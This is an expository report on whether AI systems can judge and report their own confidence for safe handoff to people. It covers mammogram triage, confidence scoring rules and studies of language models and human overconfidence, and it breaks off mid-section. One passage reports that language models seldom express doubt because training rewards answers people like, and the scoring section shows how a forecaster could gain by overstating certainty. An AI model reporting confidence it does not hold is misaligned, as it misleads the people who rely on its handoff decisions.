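# Metacognition in people and machines: can AI systems judge and report their own confidence well enough for safe handoff?

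## What metacognition and confidence mean in people and machines

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s, modeling it on "metalanguage", and researchers have since looked for the capacity in students, infants, brain-damaged patients and rats. The most measurable product of metacognition is confidence, an estimate of the chance that one's own answer or decision is right. Engineers want machines to estimate confidence because a machine that could tell its good answers from its bad ones could keep the good ones and pass the rest to a person.

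In the Dutch national breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a different rule that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested on old scans. An AI model estimated the probability of cancer for each exam and how uncertain that estimate was. When the uncertainty was low, the decision to call the woman back was based on the AI's estimate alone. When it was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers tuned the thresholds on half of 41,469 exams and tested the rule on the other half. The AI would have handled 38% of exams alone, with almost no change in recalls or cancer detection (6.6 per thousand exams, against 6.7 with two radiologists).

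The rule is safe only if the AI's uncertainty is high for most of the cancers it scores too low. This was true for a 67-year-old woman whose score was too low for a recall. Her uncertainty was high, so the rule would have sent her scan to the radiologists. A 52-year-old woman had a low score and low uncertainty, so under the rule she would have been sent home with an early cancer that the original screening had caught. Hers was the only such case in the study, which was retrospective and did not affect anyone's care.

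### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gave the description of metacognition that a lot of later work builds on. It splits thinking into two levels. The object-level does the task, such as recalling a date or reading a scan, and the meta-level keeps a model of how the object-level is doing. In monitoring, information passes up from the object-level and the meta-level updates its model. In control, the meta-level instructs the object-level to start something, carry on or stop. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Control brings back no information by itself, so a system can't detect whether its instructions are working unless it also monitors.

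Their running human example is a student preparing for an exam. She judges how well she knows each item, which is monitoring, and then spends longer on the shaky ones or stops studying, which is control. Her decisions about studying can be no better than the judgments they are based on. In an experiment Nelson ran with Leonesio, people studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test, but they recalled only 49%.

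Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for the same pair of processes in machines. They put 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions to four language models and recorded each model's confidence in its choice. Then they asked the same questions with an extra option, declining to answer. The models tended to decline where their earlier confidence had been low, and confidence predicted this far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. When the researchers pushed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, towards the pattern typical of high confidence, it declined less often, and when they pushed the other way it declined more. This is fairly strong evidence that the confidence signal controlled whether the model declined. The finding may not hold for every model, since the team left a fifth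 one, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the time.

Monitoring and control can also occur separately, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, starts from this premise. A system may have accurate information about its errors but not act on it. Or it may follow a blanket policy, such as declining every long question, without being able to tell which answers are wrong. A scan reader with the first fault would never refer the cases it had reason to doubt to radiologists, while one with the second would take up their time with the wrong scans.

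### Confidence, uncertainty and hedging

People say they are "confident" that the sun will rise and also that they got an exam answer right. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, Fleming (2023) uses the word only for belief in the success of one's own judgement or action, and uses "certainty" or "uncertainty" for everything else. Confidence and certainty can vary independently. In an experiment by Bang and Fleming, people watched a cloud of drifting dots. A boundary line then appeared, and they had to say whether the dots had moved clockwise or counterclockwise of it.

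Suppose a viewer's best guess is that the dots moved 20 degrees clockwise of the line, and the guess has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The chance that "clockwise" is right is about 98%. If the line were only 2 degrees from the best guess, the chance would drop to about 58%. The viewer's uncertainty about the dots' direction is the same in both cases, but confidence in the answer is much lower in the second. Similarly, a grainy mammogram might leave the exact size of a lump unclear but still make it obvious that the patient needs to be recalled.

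This makes behaviour hard to interpret. Fleming points out that an animal that opts out of hard trials might be estimating its chance of success, or might just be reacting to an unclear image. The same doubt applies to machines that decline questions. Kumaran and colleagues reduced this doubt by checking difficulty and wording, but did not remove it.

Hedges such as "probably" and "I'm not sure" are public statements, and a speaker can make them without consulting any internal estimate of confidence. Fleming describes experiments in which two people working together drifted towards a common scale of stated confidence, so that neither dominated. He also notes that someone who wants to sway a group may benefit from overstating their confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that language models seldom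 express doubt partly because developers train them to give answers people like, and people tend to dislike answers that contain uncertainty. A chatbot's confident tone is therefore poor evidence of how likely it is to be right.

Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds the way a specialist in optics treats a telescope. An astronomer may trust the view through it, but the specialist studies the telescope itself to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts. A machine's reported confidence needs the same scrutiny.

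Metacognition as defined here doesn't require consciousness. It requires only an estimate of one's own accuracy and some use of that estimate, so we can leave open whether a scan reader has experiences. When people press the wrong button in a fast task, an electrical signal at the scalp peaks about a tenth of a second later, before anyone has told them they were wrong. Fleming reports that researchers think the source of this signal can work unconsciously. Steyvers and Peters mention rats that wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a choice. An experimenter can measure the wait without deciding what, if anything, the rat feels.

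### Before an attempt and after it

Some self-judgements look forward, such as a student's guess about which chapters will be hard, or a person's feeling that a name they can't recall is still in memory. Others look back, such as confidence in an answer already given. Nelson and Narens found that even the forward-looking judgements correlate only weakly with one another, so they are probably based on different information.

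People use both kinds of judgement when remembering. They use a quick feeling of knowing to decide whether to search memory at all, much as a quiz contestant presses the buzzer before recalling the answer. If they find an answer, they use their confidence in it to decide whether to say it or keep looking. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies this arrangement to language models. It elicits one judgement before the model tries to solve a problem and another afterwards, and uses both to determine what happens next.

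Confidence judgements made after a decision are often better than those made before it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, discuss an experiment in which people saw a word and had to decide whether it solved an anagram they had studied. Some rated their confidence after deciding and others before. Ratings made after deciding separated right decisions from wrong ones more sharply. In a handoff, an early judgement can redirect a case before the machine has spent any time on it or done any damage, but a later one can draw on more information.

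### How a system can notice its own mistake

Making a decision can help in judging it. Fleming and Daw explain this in terms of where confidence comes from, and the mathematics is simple enough to follow in full.

Take dots that move either left or right, and code the true direction as −1 or +1. The viewer receives a noisy sample X, centred on the true value with standard deviation σ, and answers "right" if X is positive and "left" if it is negative. On a first-order account, confidence reads off the strength of the same evidence that produced the decision. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

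confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²))

With σ = 1, a weak sample of 0.05 gives a confidence of about 52%, and a strong one of 1.5 gives about 95%. If the dots really moved left but noise produced a sample of +1.5, the viewer would wrongly answer "right" with about 95% confidence. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because |X| is never negative. Noticing an error means judging one's own choice more likely wrong than right. With two options, a purely first-order system cannot do this, because any evidence strong enough to expose the mistake would have changed the answer.

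A second-order account adds a partly separate process that evaluates the decision. Fleming and Daw illustrate this with two people watching the same dots, one who acts and one who rates the actor. Their samples overlap, but each has its own noise. If the actor says "right" while the rater's sample points firmly left, the rater can put the actor's chance of being correct well under 50%. They propose that something similar happens within one person. How many errors the rater catches depends on how noisy her sample is and how much it overlaps with the actor's. If the two samples are identical, she has no extra information, and the account reduces to the first-order one. Whether a system also has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks, is a separate question.

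The rater can also learn from the choice itself. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the rater's sample favors neither option, yet her confidence is around 70% because the actor is usually right. This is why making a decision first can make the confidence rating more accurate, as the anagram result suggests.

In an intermediate arrangement, a system with a single stream of evidence can catch a mistake if more evidence arrives after it has answered. If the viewer answers "right" on the weak sample of 0.05 and then receives a new sample of −1.2, pooling the two gives about a 9% chance that "right" was correct. Without such later evidence, only the second-order arrangement can detect errors.

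Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, report that people are often aware of their mistakes without feedback, and argue that confidence and error monitoring share processing that continues after the decision. Fleming and Daw do not claim that every confidence report is second-order. All their models produce one much-cited pattern, in which confidence rises with the strength of the evidence on correct trials and falls with it on errors, so this pattern cannot be used to distinguish between the models.

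The mammogram rule is close to the first-order end. It measures uncertainty as entropy, calculated from the average cancer score of the most suspicious region in the scan. Entropy is highest when a probability is near one half and falls towards either extreme. It can therefore flag borderline scans, but it is poor at flagging a cancer that the model has firmly scored as normal tissue, which looks like what happened with the 52-year-old's scan.

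### Language models in brief

Much of the recent evidence about machines comes from language models, which learn to predict text. They process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. The token probability of an answer is the probability the model assigned to that text while generating it. The network computes these probabilities through many intermediate values, called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract information from the hidden states.

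After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on how to answer people. This post-training affects how it answers, including how readily it hedges. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. The written steps become part of the input, so a model can correct a mistake before it reaches the final answer. When a model reports that it is 80% sure, that report is also generated text.

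Token probability is the obvious candidate for a first-order signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that if stated confidence merely repeated the token probabilities, a model would have no basis for spotting its own errors. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, getting 75.5% right, and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject. Stated confidence did, and a probe on the model's hidden states predicted this much better still. The probe read those states at the line break straight after the answer, before the request to check had entered the model's input.

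Steyvers and Peters suggested that language models may not form second-order evaluations unless prompted. The Gemma result is evidence against this, and the main findings also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, though neither model is near the current frontier. The practical benefit was modest, because Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The word "metacognition" causes confusion in this field. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition; researchers apply the term to anything from a confidence estimate to a plain request that the model reflect and revise. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes intellectual humility and considering other people's perspectives. It also counts written reasoning as metacognitive, because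 the model uses it to improve its own reasoning. The rest of this report uses Nelson and Narens's narrower sense, which is the one that matters for handoff. In this sense, a system is metacognitive if it judges how its own processing is going and changes what it does because of that judgement. A model that rewrites every answer on instruction does not meet this definition, but a model that rewrites an answer only when it estimates that the answer is wrong does.

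### Five conditions for a safe handoff

A handoff that relies on a machine's assessment of itself needs all of the following to hold.

1. The system holds a signal that tracks its errors. Verboom's model seems to have had one. On exams it marked as certain, it would rank a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy scan 96% of the time, against 87% on the exams it marked as uncertain.

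2. Its report conveys that signal. The number that comes out should match how often the system is right (calibration) and should differ between its right and wrong answers (metacognitive sensitivity). A good internal signal is wasted if the report garbles it.

3. The signal survives real operating conditions. The Dutch exams all came from Utrecht, between 2003 and 2018. New scanners or a different population could alter what the model gets wrong without altering how certain it appears.

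4. The rule for handing over is set correctly. If it tolerates too little uncertainty, the radiologists end up reading nearly everything. If it tolerates too much, more women are in the position of the 52-year-old.

5. The person who receives the case does better on it, in time. Even in her case one of the two radiologists saw nothing wrong, and it took a further arbitration step to recall her. A screening clinic has room for that step, but a driver who suddenly gets the wheel back at motorway speed may have only seconds.

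## How confidence reports are scored

A machine's confidence can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three machines judge the same 100 cases and each gets 81 right. Machine A reports 95% confidence on 60 cases and gets 57 of them right. It reports 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right. Machine B reports 81% on every case. Machine C gives the same answers as A, but it reports 99% where A reports 95%, and 95% where A reports 60%.

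Now suppose a clinic sends a doctor every case with a confidence below 90%. With machine A, the doctor gets 40 cases and the machine keeps 60, with 3 errors among them. With B, the doctor gets all 100. With C, the doctor gets none, and all 19 errors go through. The three most common scores disagree about which of these machines is any good:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.164 |
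| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.154 | 0.174 |
| AUROC2 (higher is better, 0.5 is chance) | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

For each case, all three scores need only a confidence and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks for language models could supply both. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the older GPT-4 report did have some. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey, but it means a buyer usually can't look these scores up.

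### Calibration error

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then it averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A has no gap in either bin, so its error is 0. C's error is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.164, so its stated confidence is about 16 points too high on average.

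B also scores a perfect 0, although its reports give no information about individual cases. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) compares this kind of rater to a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Developers can make any machine do the same if they know its overall accuracy. For this reason, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs calibration error with a measure of how well confidence ranks the answers.

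The score also depends on the number of bins. Suppose a machine reports 72% on 50 cases and gets 39 of them right (78%), then reports 78% on another 50 and gets 36 right (72%). With ten equal bins, both groups fall in the bin from 70% to 80%, their errors cancel, and the score is 0. With twenty bins it is 0.06. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes this dependence, and also that the binned score is biased. Chance alone can push the score up. Even if A's 95% and 60% were exactly right in the long run, a fresh batch of 100 cases would seldom contain exactly 57 and 24 right answers. A's calibration error on such batches would average about 0.04, so small differences between machines mean little unless the test is large.

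Despite these faults, the measure has become standard for neural networks. The usual reference is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer classification errors.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

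Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 95% confidence costs 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one costs 0.95² = 0.9025. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score separates A from B. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why, using a split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration − resolution

- Base-rate uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall share of right answers. It depends only on accuracy, so it is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.1539 for all three machines.
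- Calibration is Σ (n_j/N)(p_j − ȳ_j)², the squared gap between each confidence level p_j and the share of right answers at that level, ȳ_j. Lower is better.
- Resolution is Σ (n_j/N)(ȳ_j − ȳ)², which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Higher is better, so the formula subtracts it.

Before rounding, the scores come out as follows:

| | Base-rate uncertainty | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
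|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1539 | 0 | 0.0294 | 0.1245 |
| B | 0.1539 | 0 | 0 | 0.1539 |
| C | 0.1539 | 0.0500 | 0.0294 | 0.1745 |

So the Brier score ranks B above C, but the better choice depends on whether anyone can correct the numbers. C's only disadvantage is its calibration. If engineers test C on enough cases with known answers, they can relabel its 99% as 95% and its 95% as 60%, which makes it equivalent to A. They can't improve B this way because it has only one label. An engineering team should therefore prefer C. A user who has to take the numbers at face value is better off with B, whose label correctly implies that about one answer in five is wrong.

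The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. Suppose a machine's best estimate is that its answer has a probability q of being right, but it reports p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. A machine whose estimate is 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60%, and 0.36 if it reports 95%. More generally, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true estimate, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

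Some natural-looking scoring rules aren't strictly proper. The review *Forecasting* (2020) mentions the linear score, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A machine that estimates 60% scores 0.52 on average if it reports that estimate honestly, but 0.60 if it claims to be certain. Calibration error isn't strictly proper either, since A would score no worse if it replaced its two informative numbers with B's single one.

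Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to what actually happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and infinite at 100%. A scores 0.39, B 0.49 and C 0.64, which is the same order as before, but with C further behind. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data there is, so the choice of rule has to reflect which errors matter most. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into the same kind of parts as the Brier score, so a tester who uses the logarithmic score can still tell whether a machine has C's fault or B's.

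Developers can use proper scores both to test machines and as rewards in training. A machine gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. That rewards honesty, but it doesn't make the estimate itself more accurate.

### How well confidence sorts the answers

AUROC2 measures only metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC2 is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half.

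A has 81 right answers and 19 wrong ones, which makes 1,539 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 912 pairs and the lower in 72, and 555 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so A scores (912 + 277.5) / 1,539 = 0.77. Every pair is a tie with B, so it scores 0.50. C ranks the cases in the same order as A, so it also scores 0.77.

The name stands for the area under the second-order receiver operating characteristic, a curve with one point for every possible confidence cut-off. Each point shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above that cut-off. A has one useful cut-off, anywhere between 60% and 95%. A gave confidence above it to 70% of its right answers (57 of 81) and 16% of its wrong ones (3 of 19).

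Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC2 less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That seems right if people or other programs will read the numbers. In a handoff, however, engineers can set the cut-off from past cases. With a cut-off of 97%, C would hand over the same 40 cases as A, so ranking matters more than calibration for this use.

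AUROC2 has a different weakness, which matters when comparing machines. It rises when a machine gets better at the task, even if the machine gets no better at judging itself. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) offers an intuitive explanation. When an answerer can only guess, it can't tell which guesses are right, however good it is at judging itself. A more knowledgeable machine guesses less often, so its confidence can more easily separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

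### From d′ to the M-ratio

To separate the two abilities, psychologists borrowed a model from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Suppose the 100 cases are scans, half of which show cancer, and the machine must label each one "cancer" or "healthy". As with the moving dots, the machine gets one noisy sample of evidence, x, from each scan. Samples from healthy scans follow a bell curve, and samples from scans showing cancer follow another of the same width but with a higher average. The machine labels a scan "cancer" whenever x is above a criterion, c.

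The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the machine can do the task, and a tester can work it out from two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of cancers that the machine calls cancer, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy scans that it calls cancer. The function z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If our machines have a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, then d′ = 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76 and c = 0. A machine that lowered its criterion would catch more cancers and raise more false alarms, but its d′ would stay the same.

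Confidence again depends on how far x lies from the criterion. An ideal observer's confidence uses all the evidence behind its decision. Ideal observers with a d′ of 1, 2 and 3 would be right 69%, 84% and 93% of the time, and with finely graded confidence their AUROC2 would be 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90. All three judge their own decisions as well as their evidence allows, but a tester who had only the AUROC2 figures would conclude that the third observer has far more self-knowledge than the first.

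Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau avoided this problem with a measure called meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a machine actually gave. A tester can estimate it from those ratings because an ideal observer's d′ determines its whole second-order curve.

For machine A the steps are short. It gave high confidence to 70% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with A's d′ of 1.76 that was highly confident in 70% of its right answers would also be highly confident in about 30% of its wrong ones. To bring that down to 16%, it would need a d′ of about 2.4, so A's meta-d′ is 2.4. Dividing this by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

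M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 2.4 / 1.76 ≈ 1.4

The M-ratio is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. A and C have the same M-ratio, and B's is 0. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions is lost by the time of the confidence judgement. Liu and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign that confidence draws on information that didn't drive the decision.

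A's high M-ratio could mean that A knows something about its answers that it didn't use in making them, but it could also come from a mix of easy and hard scans. Suppose 60 of the scans were easy and 40 were hard, and A could tell which were which but gave every scan within a group the same confidence. Its ratings then wouldn't separate the 3 easy scans it got wrong from the other 57. The meta-d′ model assumes that all cases are about equally difficult, and mixing difficulties inflates the result. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) describes this happening in experiments that adjust the difficulty as they go along. A doctor with a list of the hard scans could have produced the same confidence ratings without looking at A's answers. This hardly matters for a handoff, because the hard scans are the ones to pass on, but it makes a high M-ratio on mixed cases poor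 evidence that a machine has privileged access to its own workings.

### How well the measures themselves hold up

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested the M-ratio, which psychologists had long assumed was valid, and 16 other measures on data from people doing two-choice visual tasks. Rahnev first degraded the data by lowering confidence in a right answer, or raising confidence in a wrong one, by one point on a few percent of trials. Every measure fell, as a valid measure should.

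Rahnev next checked whether the measures also changed when they shouldn't. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, AUROC2 rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, a very large change. The M-ratio fell by 0.18, a small overcorrection. Some researchers subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it, which overcorrected by much more (0.58). The M-ratio also rose by 0.27 when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident overall, although overall confidence isn't supposed to affect it.

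The M-ratio did worst on repeatability. When the same people were tested again on another day, agreement between their M-ratios was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect, even with 400 trials a day. For d′, agreement was 0.84. The M-ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is below about 1 (roughly 69% correct), because the formula then divides by a small number. Guggenmos had already found some values that looked impossible in a public collection of confidence experiments. Among people with at least 400 trials each, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5.

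Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, since none of the other 16 measures was clearly better. He advises testers to use fairly easy tasks of a single difficulty and to check the result with a second measure. He also warns against interpreting a value below 1 as lost information, which is how Fleming and Lau had interpreted it. The same value could arise if the evidence reaches the confidence judgement intact but the person's standard for "very sure" varies from trial to trial. Katyal and Fleming agree that the M-ratio can't be used to distinguish such causes, because it doesn't model how a confidence rating is formed.

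These results come from people, and some of the problems should be milder for machines. A tester can ask a language model 10,000 questions in an afternoon, which removes most of the random error. But asking more questions won't fix the problems caused by mixed difficulty or general confidence.

### Three language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models did three tasks, each with two possible answers. They judged whether a sentence or fragment was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each model received one sentence per conversation and gave an answer with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and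 10,000 of each of the others.

| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC2 | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
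| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every M-ratio lies between 0.65 and 0.90, so all three models' confidence carried information about their errors. It carried less than an ideal observer would have extracted from the same evidence.

The table also shows how AUROC2 can mislead. GPT-5's AUROC2 falls from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changes. The drop reflects GPT-5's worse performance at telling speech from writing rather than a loss of self-knowledge. Across all nine rows, AUROC2 and d′ are strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.9). AUROC2 and M-ratio can also rank models differently. DeepSeek on the first task scores higher than Mistral on the second by AUROC2 (0.80 to 0.67) but lower by M-ratio (0.69 to 0.77).

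The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek may reflect their settings as much as the models themselves, because GPT-5 ran with its default amount of reasoning and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. The sentences presumably also varied in difficulty, which would push the M-ratios up. None of the three models is near the current frontier.

On the first task, DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time when they gave their lowest confidence. This looks like error detection, since a purely first-order system with a neutral criterion can't do it: its confidence never falls below 50%. Servajean and Servajean attribute the result to the models' criteria. A model that needs strong evidence to answer "positive" will answer "negative" to some sentences that lean slightly positive, and it will usually be wrong about them. Its confidence on these sentences is low because the evidence is close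 to its criterion. These lowest-confidence ratings made up under 2% of the trials.

A second set of experiments tested control instead of monitoring. The prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk, which should move the criterion c so that the model demands more evidence before giving that answer. GPT-5's criterion moved in the right direction in every task. On the missing "the" task, it went from −0.03 without a warning to −1.43 when one answer was risky and +0.77 when the other was. DeepSeek's and Mistral's criteria mostly moved in the right direction too, but by less. On the first task, DeepSeek's moved only from 0.21 to 0.14 and 0.31 under the two warnings, and each of these two models showed no significant shift in one comparison.

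A model could produce some of this by switching answers at random. But if a machine with d′ = 1.76 changed half of its "healthy" verdicts to "cancer" at random, its d′ would drop to about 1.07. In 23 of Servajean and Servajean's 27 comparisons, d′ showed no clear change. This suggests that the models mostly gave up the risky answer where the evidence for it was weak, as a good decision-maker should. The evidence is less clear for GPT-5, which accounts for three of the four exceptions. Its d′ on the missing "the" task differed by as much as 41% between conditions.

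### Open-ended answers

Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers. If someone asks who painted a picture, there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d′. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of case and the confidence level as the response does not solve the problem. An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) used this method, and a later version explained why it fails. Both d′ and meta-d′ are calculated from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The small differences between models reflected the shape of their confidence distributions, not their efficiency.

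Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory that Dayan had proposed. It asks how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once you see the confidence:

meta-I₂r = [H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)] / H(correct)

H is entropy in bits. For an answer with probability p of being right, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Before you see machine A's confidence, each of its answers has an 81% chance of being right, so the entropy is 0.70 bits. Once you see it, 60 of the answers have a 95% chance (0.29 bits) and 40 have a 60% chance (0.97 bits), which averages 0.56 bits. Seeing the confidence therefore removes 0.14 bits, or 20% of the uncertainty. C also scores 20%, and B scores 0.

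This works for any task in which someone can mark the answers right or wrong. A finer confidence scale also raises the score if the extra levels carry information, which Dayan counts as an advantage over the M-ratio. But the score doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. If A swapped its two labels and reported 60% on its best cases, it would still score 20%, while its AUROC2 would fall to 0.23.

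A more serious drawback is that the measure doesn't fully separate knowing more from knowing oneself better. Dayan's calculations show that an ideal first-order observer scores lower as its d′ falls, even though it still uses all the evidence it has. He offers another version that corrects for this by dividing by the score of an ideal observer with the same d′, but calculating d′ again requires a two-choice task. There seems to be no accepted equivalent of the M-ratio for open-ended questions yet. Servajean and Servajean advise caution when comparing models that differ in accuracy on such questions.

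Cacioli tested four small open models on 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. He measured confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in the answer. On the TriviaQA questions at the standard temperature, knowing a model's confidence removed between 15% (Gemma 2 9B) and 30% (Llama 3 8B base, which has no post-training) of the uncertainty about whether its answer was correct. All four models did worst on science and technology, so an overall score can hide a subject in which a model's confidence is nearly useless.

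The scores also predicted how much accuracy each model would gain by keeping only the more confident half of its answers. Llama gained 26 points, rising from 48% to 74%, and Gemma gained 17, rising from 63% to 80%. Gemma still ended up more accurate because it started well ahead. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only four models. AUROC2 ranked them in the same order, so the new measure made no practical difference here.

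An earlier version of the paper also reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Cacioli withdrew this claim after checking the program that marked the answers. The program often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence dropped from the most informative of the four models to the third. On a second set of questions, the link with accuracy disappeared. In a human check covering seven models, 18% of the answers the corrected program rejected were right, and that share varied more than twofold between models.

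## How accurately people judge themselves, and how language models compare

People tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. Psychologists found this using simple quizzes, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. In a common version, someone reads a question with two possible answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?), picks one, and states the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early results. Forty armed forces personnel at the Defense Intelligence School, 19 employees of a research institute and a group of British undergraduates were all far too confident on such quizzes. People were also overconfident about quantities. When they gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value fell outside it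 20% to 50% of the time.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 12 people with no training in judging probabilities 500 questions, such as which of two places had more inhabitants, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. They got 68% right with an average confidence of 74%. That gap is modest, but they claimed to be certain of 22% of their answers, and 15% of those were wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had reported in 1977 that people claim certainty too often when they are mistaken. If a handoff rule accepted every "certain" answer from these 12 people without a check, about one in seven of the accepted answers would be wrong.

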